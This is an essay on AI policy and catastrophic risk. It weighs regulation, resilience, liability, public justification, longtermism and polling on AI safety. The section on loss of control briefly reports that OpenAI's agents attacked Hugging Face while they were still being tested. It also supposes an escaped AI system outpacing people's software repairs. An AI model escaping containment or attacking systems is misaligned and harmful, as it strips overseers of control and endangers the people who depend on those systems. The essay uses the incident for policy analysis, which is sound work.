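Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies less to the state laws, because their heavier duties fall only on developers with revenues above $500 million. The drawback is that these duties may not cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which worry some safety advocates. Some of Amodei's requests also don't fit the charge, because a company that only wanted protection would oppose them. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed every rule.

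The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says pacing AI development would benefit established companies at the expense of newcomers and open models. Even if that is true, a cartel that raised prices and slowed development could still make a catastrophe less likely. Regulatory capture undermines safety when established companies get rules that burden their rivals but hardly affect their own work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, and for that reason doesn't want the company winning it to set the pace.

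Regulation also gives governments more power. Amodei would let the authorities block the training or release of a model under certain conditions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about making the officials trustworthy. A government with this authority could approve models from companies that help it watch its critics and delay models from companies that don't. Legislators can reduce this danger, though not remove it, by giving the decision to an independent agency, requiring published reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. The danger is most serious for someone whose main fear about AI is a permanent tyranny.

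### Resilience instead of restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor propose a different way to lower the risk. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks its dangers are not normal. Thompson concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, because models can develop abilities their developers did not foresee, such as finding security flaws.

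Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They don't reject every such measure, but they want a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has.

They expect restrictions on dangerous models to fail because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and made controls on nuclear weapons at least somewhat enforceable. The main techniques for building AI are well known, and publicly available models, including some with open weights, are at most a few months behind the best. A government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open models, then approve each new release, and perhaps control where researchers may work. Even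 then, a discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to earlier restrictions that look misguided now. In the 1990s, the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these limits, and online banking now depends on encryption. As a counterexample, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people accepted much wider police surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

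Resilience means society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without restricting who may build or release a technology. The paper's main example is computer security. Automated tools have long been far better than people at finding certain flaws in software, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. For AI, the paper suggests helping schools, hospitals and power companies to test their defences, and paying people who report flaws. It also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, because an attacker needs more than information to make a weapon. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

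Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change won't be painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and government action might have prevented some of the damage. They also admit that resilience needs money, laws and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not good at providing. A ban needs only one executive decision, which they think is part of its appeal.

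### Slow defences and loss of control

An attack may take days to prepare while a defence takes years, so restricting a new AI model can be useful even if the restriction soon fails. Suppose a new model can break into hospital computers, open models can do the same six months later, and hospitals need two years to repair their systems. The hospitals are exposed for 24 months if the developer releases the model at once, and for 18 months if it holds the model back. If the repairs took only one year, the hospitals would be exposed for 12 months without the restriction and 6 months with it. In this example, faster repairs do more good than the restriction, but the restriction still shortens the exposure. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that such a delay can help, since they say that tests before release could give defenders more time.

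Resilience also does not change AI companies' incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lack of costs to these companies an advantage of resilience. But if taxpayers pay for the defences, a developer still has little reason to spend $5 billion on preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt others. A legislature could correct this by charging developers part of the cost.

Their essay is about people who misuse AI, and its arguments are much weaker when applied to loss of control. Repaired software and DNA screening would hinder an escaped AI system too, but the system might find new flaws faster than people could repair them. The objection that restrictions burden the wrong people also fails here. If a company's own agents break out of its laboratory, the company is directly responsible, and a rule on how it trains and isolates them restricts nobody else. Such harm is not entirely hypothetical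 after the attack on Hugging Face. However, limits on release would not have prevented that attack, because the agents were still being tested. A law against loss of control has to cover what companies do with models internally, as Amodei's proposal for risk assessments before internal training would.

### What California's law has changed

Of the three American state acts on catastrophic risk, only California's SB 53 has taken effect, and there is little evidence yet of its effects. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when the act had been in force for six months. The attack doesn't prove the act failed, because the act mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and sets no standard for isolating agents.

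Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the act, alongside its existing safety policy, and he describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". If other companies do the same, the public will learn less from the legal documents than the legislature intended. The legal framework may still have some value because the state can enforce it, unlike a voluntary policy. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory. He thinks such reports have revealed a good deal when companies wrote them in good faith, but that a company could easily meet the requirements while hiding its problems. Audits by people who can read internal documents would make this harder.

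### Measures for the alarmed and the sceptical

People who fear a catastrophe and people who expect AI to be a normal technology agree on more measures than you would expect from their arguments. The table lists measures in order of the burden they place on developers, starting with resilience, which places none.

| Measure | If a catastrophe is fairly likely | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
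| Resilience | Helps against misuse, less against loss of control | Pays off against ordinary crime and disease |
| Disclosure | Reveals dangers but doesn't stop them | Costs little and helps to correct faults |
| Audits | Expose broken promises, if auditors have enough access | Useful at moderate cost |
| Liability | Too weak for the largest disasters | Works well for most harms |
| Licensing | Can stop a dangerous model in time | Mostly adds cost and protects large companies |
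| Limits on release | Gain some months against misuse | Withhold useful models for little benefit |
| Pause | Gains time for research, if rivals also pause | Delays benefits for almost nothing |

Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides support, and complain that the federal government has not acted on them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* has a longer list, which includes giving the government a better view of how companies automate AI research, and developing technology that would let countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. Both measures have few drawbacks for a sceptic, and they would make a later slowdown easier to enforce, which matters to people who are alarmed.

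Liability is one of the measures both sides can accept, but for different reasons. A sceptic may find it almost sufficient, since a company can pay for most of the harms she expects. Someone who fears a disaster that no company could pay for will agree with Amodei that AI also needs regulation.

Licences, release limits and pauses are worthwhile mainly if the alarmed view is right, though how much is lost if the sceptics are right depends on their design. A licence for laboratories that let agents do AI research would affect a handful of companies, while a licence for every capable model would affect thousands. Amodei's waiting period falls in between, because companies could go on selling their current models during it. Support for open models, by contrast, appeals to a sceptic, who expects it to spread the benefits and help defenders, but seems reckless to someone who thinks the next model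 could help a terrorist make a virus.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Even if superintelligence is impossible, such a ban could block useful systems. Officials would have to define the forbidden systems before anyone had built one, and a cautious definition could also cover models that are merely very good at finding new drugs. If superintelligence is coming soon, the ban would give up its benefits, and it would lower the risk only if other countries enforced the same ban.

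## Whether a state may regulate on contested grounds

A law could lower the risk from AI at a reasonable cost and still be wrong to impose. Many people think a government may restrict someone's freedom only for reasons that person could accept. Citizens disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and about whether it would be a great loss if future generations never existed. A law justified by a particular view on either question may therefore force some people to live by other people's beliefs.

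### Reasons that every citizen could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government in a liberal democracy may not restrict anyone's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on publishing the weights of AI models. The government would have to persuade the companies and researchers who benefit from open models that a speculative future risk justifies giving those models up. Such explanations matter most, they argue, when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others.

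In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens owe one another reasons that all of them could reasonably accept, at least on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. Philosophers call this requirement public justification. Religious doctrines cannot supply such reasons, because reasonable people hold different ones. Rawls allowed appeals to science only where its conclusions are not controversial.

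By this standard, the claim that extinction would be terrible because it prevents trillions of lives resembles a religious doctrine, since people can reject it without making a factual mistake. The claim that AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone differs because practically everyone agrees that this outcome would be a disaster. People disagree only about whether 3% is right, which better evidence could in principle settle.

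Tokson replies that the principle, if taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws and prevent most new ones. He thinks only the most radical libertarian would want governments to wait for precise figures before acting on a catastrophic risk. Governments did not wait for such figures before acting on climate change or pandemics, so rules on both are a good test of the principle.

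If a state may not regulate on the basis of controversial beliefs, the climate rules it may adopt depend on what counts as controversial. Almost all climate scientists accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, so the state may require power companies to cut emissions, even if some citizens reject the science. But how strict the rule should be depends on the damage expected in 2100 and on the discount rate, and economists disagree widely about both. A state that had to wait for them to agree could hardly set any limit.

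Pandemic rules are a harder test of the principle. In March 2020, governments closed schools and confined healthy people to their homes while estimates of the virus's death rate still varied widely. Reasonable people disagreed about those measures then and still do, but an order to isolate people who have tested positive relies only on facts that almost everyone accepts. The principle therefore allows isolation and forbids general confinement. Many people would welcome that result, but the principle would also have forbidden a two-week closure in a city whose hospitals were filling up.

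Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses the pandemic as a warning against rushed AI regulation. People were already dying of Covid when governments acted, whereas nobody has observed the early stages of an extinction caused by AI, and this difference supports his argument. Tokson himself concedes that AI is more uncertain than the precedents he uses.

Tokson could have made a stronger point about whose freedom is at stake. A company that releases a powerful model also acts on a contested belief, that the release is safe enough, and exposes strangers to part of the risk. Someone who stores explosives in a terraced house can't demand that the neighbours prove the explosives will go off. But the state still has to show that the danger is more than imaginary, because if claiming to be afraid were enough, anyone could block anyone else's activities.

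The two sides therefore assign the burden of proof differently. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict freedom, whereas Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, places it on those who want to set aside a possible catastrophe, because wrongly ignoring one would do so much harm. He points out that criminal courts also set the burden according to the harm a mistake would do. Prosecutors have to meet a high standard because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms, by contrast, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

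If the evidence a government needs depends on how bad a mistake would be, it needs much stronger evidence for a ten-year pause than for a reporting requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that forecasts need less justification when they are used for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

The American state laws are fairly easy to justify even on the strict principle. Nearly every citizen wants to avoid the harms in California's findings, which include hacking and biological attacks, and one can accept the law without believing in superintelligence. A ban on open models to prevent extinction would not satisfy the principle.

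### Sacrifices that voters would refuse

Shulman and Thornley object to longtermist policy for a related reason. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme burdens on living people for even a minuscule cut in existential risk. In their examples, the government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carries a slight existential risk. It could also build underground colonies and train their permanently isolated residents to rebuild civilization. It would pay for these measures by raising taxes on consumption and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks.

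Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. This is a prediction about voters, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor ask what the state owes to those who disagree. Popularity doesn't answer that question, because a majority can support a law that is unjust to a minority or reject one that rests on reasons everyone ought to accept. Shulman and Thornley add that there are clear moral objections to imposing a policy most citizens reject.

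They propose that governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and spend extra on the far future only as much as citizens are willing to pay. American agencies have already counted what people would pay to benefit others. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on wheelchair access, it noted that the rule would be worthwhile even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies for it on average. If each American would pay $5 a year for the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people now alive but might let humanity recover.

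One can apply the same test to AI rules. A reporting law that costs $100 million a year costs about 30 cents per American, so even slight concern for later generations could justify it, if people believed it would help those generations. A rule that costs 1% of GDP costs $850 per person, or 170 times the $5 in Shulman and Thornley's example, so its benefits to people now alive would have to provide almost all of the justification.

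How much citizens would pay also depends on how they are asked. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermists could persuade the public. A sceptic could equally conclude that most people have no settled view for a government to measure.

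They expect their compromise to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy would, partly because each precaution leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but a second measure that halves the other chance lowers it by only another 0.25. This argument is convincing for pandemics, where many of the best precautions are affordable, but it is less certain for AI. If cheap safety research doesn't work, a costly pause might be the only measure that lowers the risk much.

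Toby Ord denies that longtermism must demand excessive sacrifices. He points out that most people believe everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, yet nobody infers that governments may demand unlimited sacrifices for foreigners. A longtermist can likewise accept limits on what the state may force people to give up. His own proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world should spend at least a hundred times as much as it does now on reducing existential risk, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1% of its income in the long run. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost the United States about 0.14% of GDP a year.

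Thornley answered that their criticism concerns only the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. Other longtermist arguments may not demand too much, but a government can't use them to determine how much a project must reduce risk per billion dollars to deserve funding. Ord successfully defends longtermists against the charge of fanaticism, but the limits he adds come from other moral and political principles. A legislature would still need some method, such as cost-benefit analysis, to decide how strict an AI law should be.

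### Who speaks for people not yet born

Future people can't vote, so somebody else has to decide what they would want. In an essay for Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Wallach illustrate the danger with an imaginary government that devotes a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, orders universities to study little else, and requisitions factories to build missiles. Some spending on asteroids is sensible, and they do not claim to know how much. They object that an appeal to the far future sounds so obviously right that people may forget to ask who will bear the burden.

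*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes a broader attack, accusing longtermists of refusing to discount the future, having a single priority, and overlooking climate change, pandemics and all that AI could do against them. Some of this is inaccurate. Greaves and MacAskill discuss pandemics and asteroids as well as AI, and Shulman and Thornley would spend thirty times as much on biological risks as on AI. It is also possible to refuse to discount future lives and still value a euro in 2100 less than a euro today.

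CEPS makes a stronger argument when it objects that survival is not enough. Future people will presumably also want education, good jobs and healthy ecosystems, which AI might help provide. A spokesperson for future people could therefore oppose a pause as easily as support one.

Shulman and Thornley let living citizens decide, which avoids needing a spokesperson, but future people then count only as much as living people care about them. Wales has tried something in between. A 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A similar office for AI could force a legislature to answer long-term objections in public while leaving the decision with people voters can remove.

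Shulman and Thornley also recognize that many people fear what longtermists would do with power. They ask longtermists to commit to the compromise and not to lobby in private for more. Outsiders could not easily check whether longtermists kept that promise, which is another reason to require published calculations for any rule that depends on benefits to future generations.

### Warnings from people with something to gain

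Some critics think that talk of catastrophe serves the companies that build AI. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Carnegie Council published a similar suspicion about money. Kaspersen and Wallach observe that institutes that study existential risk get much of their funding from billionaires who are also investing in AI, while research on applications that do harm today struggles to find any. (Whether large companies would also capture the rules themselves is a separate question.)

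Price responds to *Nature* by citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The launch went ahead and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, whereas management aimed for 1 in 100,000. Price concludes that attacks on the motives of people who give warnings are mostly irrelevant, unless they bear on whether the advice is credible.

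The Challenger story is told with hindsight, and few people remember the engineers who warned of disasters that never happened. It still shows that people with an interest in going ahead can underestimate a danger. AI companies have interests on both sides, since they may gain if investors believe their models are immensely powerful and lose if a legislature believes the models are too dangerous to sell.

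Who makes an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound, but their interests matter a great deal when nobody else can check the evidence. If a company claims that private tests have revealed a frightening ability, outsiders have only its word, and they should discount the claim according to what the company stands to gain. Because the danger may still be real, independent auditors should be allowed to see the tests.

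Funding can also distort a field without making any argument invalid. If donors pay for fifty papers on extinction and two on unfair hiring software, a legislator will find many sophisticated arguments about extinction and few about hiring, however serious each problem is. Public money for neglected subjects would correct this better than ignoring the fifty papers.

The claim that warnings are advertising has only mixed support. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay, which is consistent with the claim. But The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and people rarely resign to promote their employer. If the companies hoped to win over the public or avoid regulation, the warnings have so far failed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age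 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 91% thought it important to establish guardrails.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

A common complaint is that hearing about extinction risk from AI makes people stop worrying about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

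Participants read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

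Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table compares ratings of immediate harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
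| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, and only one is. After adjustment for the many hypotheses tested, only the first study's rise of 0.18 is clearly significant. The second study's fall of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold (adjusted *P* = 0.051), which is too close to dismiss. But it did not recur in the larger third study, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The format had also changed, as each participant in the second study rated one randomly chosen harm, while those in the third rated all of them.

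In the third study, all groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care much less about present harms. But they measured opinions after a single exposure, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

More importantly, participants can rate one danger highly without lowering their rating of another, while a legislative committee with ten days of hearings has to divide them between subjects. Critics can therefore accept every number in the experiments and still argue that catastrophe takes up scarce time, staff and research money. Legislators who have passed a law on catastrophic risk may also feel that they have dealt with AI, and leave a bill on hiring software for another year. To test this version of the argument, researchers would have to compare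 hearings, bills and agency budgets before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

Legislators' time is limited, as critics say, but the two kinds of risk don't always compete for it. The European Union regulated both hiring software and systemic risk in one act. An auditor who can read a developer's internal records can look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. Price recommends that the same community work on both kinds of risk, to avoid inefficient specialization. Competition is more likely when a measure serves only one purpose, such as research on controlling superintelligence. Critics can fairly ask what else the money for such a measure would have bought.

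A writer for Talking Points Memo objects instead that talk of extinction is a "grandiose distraction" from smaller disasters, because people end up arguing about how a language model could make a pathogen without laboratory staff. He still wants government oversight, and compares the present situation to a Manhattan Project run by private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the winner and no safety rules. His objection largely doesn't apply to the state laws, because they cover disasters far smaller than extinction.

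### What Americans tell pollsters

Several polls in September 2026 asked Americans about catastrophic risk and the pace of AI. Politico commissioned one from the research firm Public First, and both the conservative outlet The Blaze (*Poll*, 2026) and the progressive outlet Common Dreams (*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*) reported it as a sign of broad public alarm. The table compares it with the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times and the Quinnipiac University Poll, and closely paraphrases the questions.

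| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico | Should development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to September 20 | Would slowing down AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
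| Reuters/Ipsos | Which matters more, developing AI safely or staying ahead of other countries? | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| Quinnipiac, September 30 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

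These answers are not probability estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", and "moderate risk" can mean almost anything. Common Dreams' figure of 63% includes the 26% who chose that option. Even people's numerical estimates of extinction risk can change by a factor of hundreds of thousands depending on the wording. The polls therefore show that people are uneasy, but give little information about how likely they think extinction is.

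Support for halting AI depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few people want to stop AI completely. Most respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. This is compatible with the Reuters/Ipsos result, because a person can want both countries to slow down and her own to stay ahead. But it suggests that a pause by the United States alone could quickly lose support.

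Voters of both parties share much of this concern. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on both the left and the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 58% on the left and 44% on the right favoured a pause. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

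So voters clearly accept independent safety standards, even if they don't accept strict longtermism. Most supporters probably have no view about trillions of future lives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. But none of the questions in the table includes a price. "Even if it slows down AI development" is vague, and someone who accepts a slowdown might not accept paying $850 a year. Shulman and Thornley's method depends on how much people would pay. An 86% majority also can't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, because the principle is meant to protect the other 14%.

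### The politics of late 2026

Public concern has produced unusual alliances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September. Common Dreams reports that Sanders complained there that the public had "virtually no input" and that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI. His complaint turns the objection about legitimacy against companies, because if a state needs acceptable reasons to restrict a company, a company may also need them to expose the public to a serious risk.

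Trump wrote on September 19 that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI, and Lina Khan argued that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. Lind treats the two as allies against new, comprehensive regulation, but Khan also wrote that any new efforts should go alongside enforcement. Her warning that debates about new laws shouldn't distract from existing ones is a more practical version of the distraction claim. But existing law mostly acts after the harm, and no company could pay for the largest disasters.

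AI decided few votes in November's midterm elections. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. But when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in the network's exit polls, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The two results may both be right, since an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the most important one.

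Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. People often oppose data centres because of electricity, water or noise, so these votes are weak evidence of support for a law on catastrophic risk. A Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes heard a more general complaint from voters, that the world was changing faster and was less and less in their control.

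The Cato Institute opposes a national ban on data centres and thinks local communities should decide whether to allow them to be built. Local control makes sense for data centres because their noise and water use affect the people nearby. But a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and no town can vote to keep it out, so a national legislature is the lowest level of government at which most Americans who bear the risk have a say.
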